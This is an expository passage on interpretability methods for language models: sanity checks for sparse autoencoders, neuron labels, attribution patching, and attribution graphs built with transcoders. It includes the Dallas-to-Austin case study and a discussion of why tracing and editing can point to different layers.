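SAEs trained on the same model and texts can learn different features if their random seeds differ. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues suggest a reason in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They found that the feature directions stay close to their random starting points during training, and that the loss stops falling early. To see how much the rest of the training matters, they trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with some parts fixed at random values. In one version, every feature direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of its starting point. The table compares their fully trained SAEs with the randomised ones.

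| Measure | Fully trained | Randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Score of the automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a named concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

If features that barely moved from their random starting directions can score this well, two SAEs with different starting points can both score highly with different features.

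Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Each activation had 100 entries and was the sum of about 20 features drawn from a set of 3,200. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; one of them recovered only 3. The fourth design, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features on each input, recovered 99.9%.

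In real text, some concepts are far more common than others. When Korznikov and colleagues reproduced this imbalance in synthetic data, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. If real models are similar, SAEs will tend to miss rare concepts, which may be the ones a safety researcher cares about most. However, real activations may not be sums of independent features, so these percentages do not apply directly to real models.

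### Good labels for an untrained model

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights, which had learned nothing. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to label 100 features from each SAE. To score a label, they marked tokens correctly in some texts and wrongly in others, then had the Llama model use the label to identify the correctly marked texts.

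In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores differed more in the smallest models, and Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model found a clear difference between trained and random weights. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of a token, including repeats. The scores then fell nearly to chance.

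One possible explanation for the control result is that a transformer with random weights still receives the same vector every time the word "snow" occurs, and its residual stream passes much of that vector on. An SAE can therefore find a feature that is active only on "snow". The label "the word snow" will be correct, but it won't describe anything the model has learned.

Heap and colleagues found signs of this by measuring how each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

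$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

where p_v is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token v. A feature that is active on only one token has H = 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has H = 3. In the trained models, H rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In the random ones, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

SAEs seem to find more complex features in trained models, but the usual scores don't reflect this. An average label score of 0.9 is weak evidence that an SAE has found the concepts a model computes with, unless the same pipeline scores much worse on a copy of the model with random weights. The same comparison would be useful for neuron labels.

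### Neurons as a basis for circuits

The evidence that neurons are worse units than features depends partly on an unfair comparison. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier studies compared SAE features with the entries of an MLP block's output vector. These entries are coordinates of the residual stream, which has no natural axes. The real neurons are the block's hidden units, before the output matrix mixes them.

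Arora and colleagues compared the options on subject-verb agreement. Llama 3.1 8B has to prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They ranked the units by their estimated contribution to this preference, kept the top ones and replaced all the others with their average activations. Faithfulness is the share of the preference that remains:

$$\mathrm{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

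Faithfulness is (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)), where m is the score of "have" minus the score of "has". It is measured for the circuit (C), the full model (M), and the model with every unit set to its average value (∅). If the three values are 3.6, 4 and 0, faithfulness is 0.9. The researchers also removed the circuit and kept everything else, which should bring the ratio close to zero.

Circuits made of real neurons needed about a hundredth as many units as circuits made of output entries. A better way of estimating contributions closed the remaining gap with SAE features. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. The SAE circuits could include the unexplained remainder as an extra unit, which a neuron circuit does not need, so the comparison was fair to the SAEs.

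On the question about Dallas, 257 neurons had high estimated contributions. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with especially meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For every group except "state", changing the activations altered the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states.

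This is good evidence that some neurons have useful labels, but the researchers chose the 23 neurons partly because their labels made sense. The explanation leaves out the other 234, about nine in ten. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The comparison between neurons and SAEs also covers only sparsity, and both could be sparse and still have poor labels.

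### How many neurons have one job

Cammarata makes a much stronger claim about labels, based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that count each neuron as two poles, one for each sign of its activation. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles do a single main job, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% do two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Counting poles instead of neurons raises the single-job share, since a neuron with an unrelated job for each sign counts as two single-job poles. But this seems reasonable, because the sign also determines which way the neuron pushes the stream.

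The estimate depends more on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation and treats the phrase as an offshoot of the same job, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might count two jobs. Including weak activations also adds related topics. The Titanic neuron, for instance, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata says that the percentage changes with such choices and that one shouldn't rely on its exact value.

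Cammarata disagrees with the superposition hypothesis about what a model does when it has too few neurons. Under superposition, the model packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Cammarata instead expects coarser neurons, such as a single neuron for all cars that splits into neurons for particular cars when the model has more neurons. Cammarata found this pattern after training versions of the image model InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. With changes to the architecture, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. These results come from an image model, so they are only indirect evidence about language models.

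Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to read neurons' output vectors, and tested their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Unlike Cammarata's figure, this one concerns what a neuron outputs on a single occasion, so a neuron that responds to both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel does not count if it adds "John" both times. The figure also depends on the lens, which could miss a concept that has no matching token, or one in the early layers, where the lens is unreliable.

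Two of their other findings support the use of labels. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning in most layers, so labels from different layers use roughly the same vocabulary. Researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. The labels of the whole group may therefore explain an answer the model recalls, though a single neuron's label rarely does.

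Shone and Dunlap also tested neurons for safety work, choosing them by their descriptions, the passages that activate them and their lens readouts. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods for steering. Labels that were merely plausible would be unlikely to help with both detection and steering.

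### How much of a model each could label

An SAE can give labels to most of what is in an activation. In Gemma-2-2B, the trained SAEs explained about 85% of the variance at the layer studied, and the labels for their features scored well on average. But the features are parts of the SAE, not of the model, so labelling every feature correctly would still not label any of the model's components. The features are more useful for reading the model's intermediate states, although the problems with seeds, absorption and the unexplained remainder still apply.

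Every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already has an automatic description, but the share with good labels is much less certain. Tigges and colleagues say that most neurons in their model have a single computational role or one that is overwhelmingly important, and that some are mixed. Together with Cammarata's estimate of 90% of poles, this suggests that useful labels are possible for more than half of the neurons in the models studied, and perhaps for nearly all. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% figure but has not yet reported results. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody outside the labs can check whether the findings apply to the labs' closed models.

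These labels mostly describe strong activations. Tigges and colleagues justify this by showing that setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. Their count covers only neurons in the expert blocks, which the model uses selectively, and leaves out a shared block that is always on. When inneratom-ai included that block, the model needed 12 to 18% of its active neurons, depending on how they were ranked. Bushnaq's warning about the loss scale also applies here, since the model could stop being able to do something rare and the loss might still rise by only 2.9%.

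The two approaches may suit different parts of the model. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because compression is more necessary in the stream and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If this is right, neurons are the better units for labelling what an MLP block does, while reading the stream still requires learned directions or a lens. The evidence from 2026 fits this division, though nobody has tested it directly.

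Anthropic's interpretability researchers once used SAEs to pursue a complete inventory of a model's components, but this is no longer their main aim. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has shifted towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months.

Even if every neuron had a perfect label, there would be too many labels to read. At the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss, inneratom-ai found that the share of neurons needed per token falls from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, which is still about 286,000 neurons. To explain one answer, a researcher has to find the few hundred neurons that matter for it and work out how they affect one another.

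## Tracing which parts produced an answer

Tracing methods work backwards from a model's answer to the parts that produced it. The simplest method relies on the residual stream being a sum, and the more elaborate methods are meant to recover the intermediate steps.

### Splitting a score into contributions

Direct logit attribution takes the vector that each component wrote at the last position and measures how far it points towards the answer's row of the unembedding. Component c contributes

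$$\frac{w_v \cdot o_c}{r}$$

to the score of token v, where o_c is the component's output, w_v is the token's row, and r is the number by which the final normalisation divides the stream.

Suppose one head contributes 1.2 to the score of "Austin", a second head −0.4 and an MLP block 2.1, and everything else adds up to zero. The score is 1.2 − 0.4 + 2.1 = 2.9. The MLP block contributes the most, but if it also adds 2.0 to the score of "Houston", it favours "Austin" over "Houston" by only 0.1. Researchers therefore often measure how much each part contributes to the difference between two tokens' scores, rather than to a single token's score.

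The split treats r as fixed, but r depends on the length of the whole stream, and therefore on every component. If removing the MLP block lowers r from 10 to 8, the two heads' combined 0.8 becomes 0.8 × 10/8 = 1.0. The score then falls by 1.9, although the split attributes 2.1 to the block.

Indirect effects can cause much larger errors. Suppose an earlier head copies "Texas" to the last position, and this causes the MLP block to write "Austin". The head's vector may not point towards "Austin", so its direct contribution is zero, but removing the head would eliminate most of the block's contribution of 2.1. For the name movers in GPT-2 small, direct contributions instead overstate the effect of removal, because later heads make up for part of the loss. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found in *Circuit Tracing* that direct contributions predicted the effects of ablations less accurately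 than a measure that also included paths of several steps.

### Gradients as a substitute for patching

Activation patching captures indirect effects, because the later layers recompute their outputs after the swap. But it needs a separate run for every part, which for the neurons of GPT-2 XL means 307,200 runs on a single prompt. Attribution patching estimates all these effects together from the gradient of the output measure M:

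$$s_c \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial h_c} \cdot \big(h_c^{\text{clean}} - h_c^{\text{corrupt}}\big)$$

Suppose the clean prompt asks about Dallas and the corrupt one about Oakland, and M is the score of "Austin" minus the score of "Sacramento". If a neuron's activation is 3 on the first prompt and 1 on the second, and M rises by 0.4 per unit of activation, the estimated effect on M is 0.4 × (3 − 1) = 0.8. Barez and colleagues describe a version that scores every connection between components with two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas an older search method needs a separate run for each connection it tests.

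The estimate assumes that M changes linearly between the two activations, which fails badly when a head puts nearly all its attention on one token. For example, a head attending to two tokens might put 99% of its attention on the first because that token's query–key score is 4.6 higher. If a patch removed this difference, attention on the first token would fall to 50%, a drop of 49 percentage points. But the slope at 99% is only 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 per unit of score, so the gradient predicts a drop of 4.6 × 0.0099, or about 5 points.

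Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two activations, but they require more backward passes. Arora and colleagues used ten in their comparison of neurons and autoencoder features. Another method, RelP, needs only one. It treats each nonlinear function as multiplication by the factor that function applied on this input. In almost every setting Arora and colleagues tried, RelP found better circuits than integrated gradients. But it also treats the attention weights as constants, so it misses any effect a part has by changing where a head attends.

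In practice, these scores are useful for shortlisting parts to test. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) used RelP to choose candidate neurons in Pythia-1B before testing them by intervention. All 18 neurons in the final circuit were among the top 35 by both RelP and integrated gradients, and the two methods shared 44 of their top 50. The paper also notes that following paths through later MLP blocks can credit two neurons for the same effect, one upstream of the other, while ignoring those paths undervalues neurons that work through later blocks.

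### Building an attribution graph

A ranking of neurons doesn't show what one part of the model passes to another. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in March 2025, are meant to show this for a single prompt.

The first step is to replace the MLP blocks with transcoders. A transcoder works like a sparse autoencoder, except that it receives an MLP block's input and predicts the block's output. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

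$$z^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\,h^{\ell}), \qquad \hat m^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, z^{k}$$

Here h^ℓ is the stream at layer ℓ, z^ℓ the feature strengths, and m̂^ℓ the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero.

A model that runs on these predictions only roughly copies the original. For an 18-layer research model, the copy that used the largest transcoder, with 10 million features, had the same top next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The researchers had picked prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident, so the rate on ordinary text may well be higher. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, even a transcoder with 30 million features had a reconstruction error of about 22%, roughly twice the error on the 18-layer model.

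The researchers therefore tie the copy to one prompt in two steps. They freeze the attention weights and the normalisation at the values they had in the original model on that prompt, and they add an error term wherever a transcoder's prediction differs from the real MLP output. These steps guarantee that the copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two reach the answer in the same way.

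With everything else frozen, one feature affects another linearly. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell} e_t \cdot J_\ell\, d_s^{\ell}$$

where a_s is the source's activation, d_s^ℓ the vector it adds at layer ℓ, and e_t the direction the target reads. J_ℓ is the Jacobian from layer ℓ to the target's layer. Unlike the Jacobian in the J-lens, it belongs to a single prompt, and it leaves out paths through other MLP blocks. Suppose the source has an activation of 3 and the rest of the formula comes to 0.5. The edge is then 1.5. If the target's other edges are 0.9 and −0.4, its total input is 2.0.

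Edges also start at the prompt's tokens and the error terms, and they end at features or at the scores of possible answers. A full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it last. They add up the strength of all paths from each node to the answer and drop the nodes whose total is weak. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains.

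Two scores measure how much a graph depends on its error terms. Completeness is roughly the share of the nodes' input that comes from tokens and features, with more weight on the nodes that influence the answer most. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that traces back to the prompt. It is lower because errors enter at every step. If each node gets 80% of its input from tokens and features, only about half of the influence (0.8³) remains after three steps back.

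On one example prompt, a graph built with the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. A graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. Cross-layer features help because they shorten the paths, but they can also hide steps. After "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the single-layer graph showed a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, and Copenhagen and Denmark features that strengthened each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph collapsed the Copenhagen features into the first layer and did not show this interaction. If the original model works the way the single-layer graph shows, the simpler cross-layer graph is less faithful to it.

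Ameisen and colleagues also checked the graphs against the original model. The influence of one feature on another in a graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much the second feature changed when they ablated the first. When they changed a feature in both the frozen copy and the original, the results were similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged over more layers. Short paths in a graph are therefore more reliable than long ones.

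### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered "Austin". It could have recalled Texas first and then its capital, or it could have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

Researchers labelled the features in the graph by hand and grouped those with similar roles. "Dallas" features fed "Texas" features, and "capital" features fed a group that promotes the names of capitals. These two paths met in a group that promotes "Austin". The "Dallas" features also connected directly to the "Austin" group, so the model seems to use the two-step route and the shortcut together.

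Next, they changed these groups in the original model, having fixed the labels and groups beforehand.

| Change to Claude 3.5 Haiku | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" features weaken, "say a capital" features barely change, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" features weaken and "Texas" features barely change |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives answers that are not capitals |
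| Suppress "Texas" and activate "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

For the last test, the researchers took the California features from a prompt about Oakland and swapped them into the prompt about Dallas. The answer changed even though Dallas was still in the prompt, which is hard to explain if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. When the researchers swapped in features for places that were not US states, they sometimes had to amplify them more to change the answer.

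The evidence about the answers is stronger than the evidence about the intermediate features. The method holds part of the model fixed during an intervention, which guarantees some of the agreement between features. The researchers also set features to negative multiples of their normal values, a much larger change than switching them off. Still, Arora and colleagues found the same steps in the neurons of a Llama model without using transcoders.

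The Dallas example is one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then explained only a small part of what the model did. When a graph works, a trained reader can often spot a key mechanism within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture in one to two hours, but testing that picture takes longer. Because each graph takes this much time, the method suits specific questions about important cases, such as why Opus 4.6 ignored its rigged calculator.

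### What frozen attention and missing features hide

A graph shows what information an attention head moved but not why the head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer "Sally" but leaves out the interesting step, which is how an induction head found the earlier "Sally". Someone who knew nothing about induction heads would learn only that the model copied the name.

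Some gaps are harder to fill. When Haiku 3.5 chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph linked the answer to features that mark the text after "(B)". It did not show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. With further work, the researchers found three features that respond to correct options, but they could only guess how these direct attention. Their usual interventions would not reveal this either, because they keep the attention weights fixed, as the graph does.

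Training a model to use fewer attention links can make its attention easier to trace. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrained GPT-2 so that most attention links had no effect. Accounting for 90% of the attribution then required 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads, and attributing each graph's edges to attention took minutes instead of hours. The resulting graphs describe the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

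Error terms can also block a trace. When a user hid a request for malware in scrambled spelling, Haiku 3.5 refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not tell what triggered the refusal. Graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity can help explain an answer. In Haiku 3.5, features for "can't answer" are on by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher has to notice that the "can't answer" features were off, for example by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person.

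### Graphs on open models

Anthropic released its tracing code in May 2025, in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*. According to a joint post introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, by August people had made over 7,000 graphs on the Neuronpedia website, and several groups had reproduced many of the original findings on small open models. The mechanisms in these models were often less interesting than those in Haiku 3.5, perhaps because smaller models do less.

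Training the transcoders was the main obstacle for outside researchers, but it now takes less compute. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B, with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, in 17 hours on one machine with eight H100 GPUs. Their method still freezes attention. For this model and GPT-2, they report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95. These are higher than Anthropic's figures, but the models are smaller and the prompts differ, so the method may not have improved.

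Other papers from 2026 apply the graphs to new questions. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* traces backwards from a probe's output instead of a token's score. This can show which features the probe responds to. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses the graphs to study how models plan ahead, but traces only the 7,500 most influential features on each prompt because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* extends the method to a Gemma model that also takes images, but experts still have to work out the final circuit from each graph.

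Some replications suggest that transcoders compute things differently from the model they imitate. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* found hints of this, though it also recovered interesting structure in how GPT-2 decides whether one number is greater than another. Addition is a clearer example. Other researchers have found evidence that transformers place numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry. According to the joint post, however, attribution graphs show separate features for particular combinations of digits rather than the helix. A transcoder can give the right output on every prompt and still split one continuous structure into many pieces, each with its own label.

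### Where a trace finds a fact and where an edit works

The place identified by a trace is not necessarily where the model stores a fact. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues studied facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They added noise to the subject's embeddings, which made GPT models lose the answer, and then restored the original activations one place at a time. Restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back much of the answer's probability. When the researchers rewrote the weights of one MLP block in that region, the models gave the intended new answers, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there.

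In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing a fact to a layer helps predict where an edit will change it. They edited facts at many different layers and found that some layers were much better to edit than others, but the strength of a fact's trace at a layer was almost no help in predicting whether an edit there would succeed. They could often change a fact by editing a layer where the trace had found very little.

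The residual stream makes this less surprising. Suppose layer 17 adds 3 to the score of "Seattle". If an edit to layer 6 leads the model to add 5 to the score of "Rome", the answer changes even though layer 17 still adds 3 to "Seattle". The edit works because layer 6 can influence the answer, as any layer before the end might. Restoring an activation instead tests whether that activation is enough to bring back the original answer on a damaged run.

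Anyone who claims that a component is "the" site of a function therefore needs to say which test it passed. Information may be easiest to read at one layer, most damaging to remove at another, and easiest to overwrite at a third. Pettyjohn and colleagues found a similar mismatch for toxic text, where the parts that showed the fewest toxic words were among the best to edit. A function may also have no single site. The Dallas graph has two routes to "Austin", and Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's post lists as an open question whether models store a fact in one place or redundantly across several layers.

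### From one prompt to a role label

A role label has to hold across prompts, but the attention weights and error terms in a graph come from a single prompt. The joint post compares graphs to execution traces, which record what a program did on one run. For example, a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds numbers in general.

Collecting more graphs helps less than one might expect, because different features can do the same job on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku 3.5 completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. One feature can also do different jobs. One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph responds to law and government in Texas, which hardly matters for naming the capital but might matter a great deal in a question about courts.

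One alternative is to read the connections from the transcoder's weights, which are the same on every prompt. The strength of the connection between two features is the dot product of the first feature's output vector and the second's input vector. But among millions of features, many strong connections have no effect because the two features are never active together. Weighting each connection by how often both features are active together removes many of these, but it can also remove real connections in which one feature keeps another inactive.

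The approach worked best for addition, where Ameisen and colleagues could test all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. On 36 + 59, one path in Haiku 3.5 estimates the rough size of the sum, while another looks up that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. When they suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98. When they kept only the features active on such sums, most of the connections made sense. They had first used ordinary text to label one of these features as a feature for sums ending in 5, but testing all the sums showed that it responds to a 6 and a 9. Few tasks can be checked this completely, and labels for features that concern refusal or deception could contain the same kind of mistake.

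For tasks that nobody can test exhaustively, researchers have to compare many graphs and group parts that play similar roles. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes grouping the features in a graph automatically to save human labour. *ADAG* automates the grouping of neurons. For each neuron on each prompt, it records how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. It then groups neurons that are similar in both respects, and language models describe the groups.

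For eight groups that people had already picked out of the Dallas circuit, the automatic descriptions predicted what activates a group about as well as an expert's descriptions did, with an average correlation of 0.77 compared with the expert's 0.78. They predicted a group's effect on the output better than the expert's did, with 0.81 compared with 0.65. When *ADAG* formed its own groups from all 50 questions about capitals, most had little effect on the answer when switched off, but switching off one labelled "capital city first token" changed the answer from "Austin" to "Texas".

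The method writes and scores its descriptions on the same prompts, so the scores do not measure whether a label holds on other prompts. A second experiment suggests that some labels would not. When a hurried user asked about leftover pills, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave harmful advice 28% of the time. Switching off 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the rate to 88%, though more of the replies were incoherent. Switching off a group labelled "urgent medication reminders" lowered it to zero. The paper concludes that this group probably handles following instructions in general, although the result also seems to fit the label. A researcher would have to trace prompts unrelated to medicine to discover this general role.
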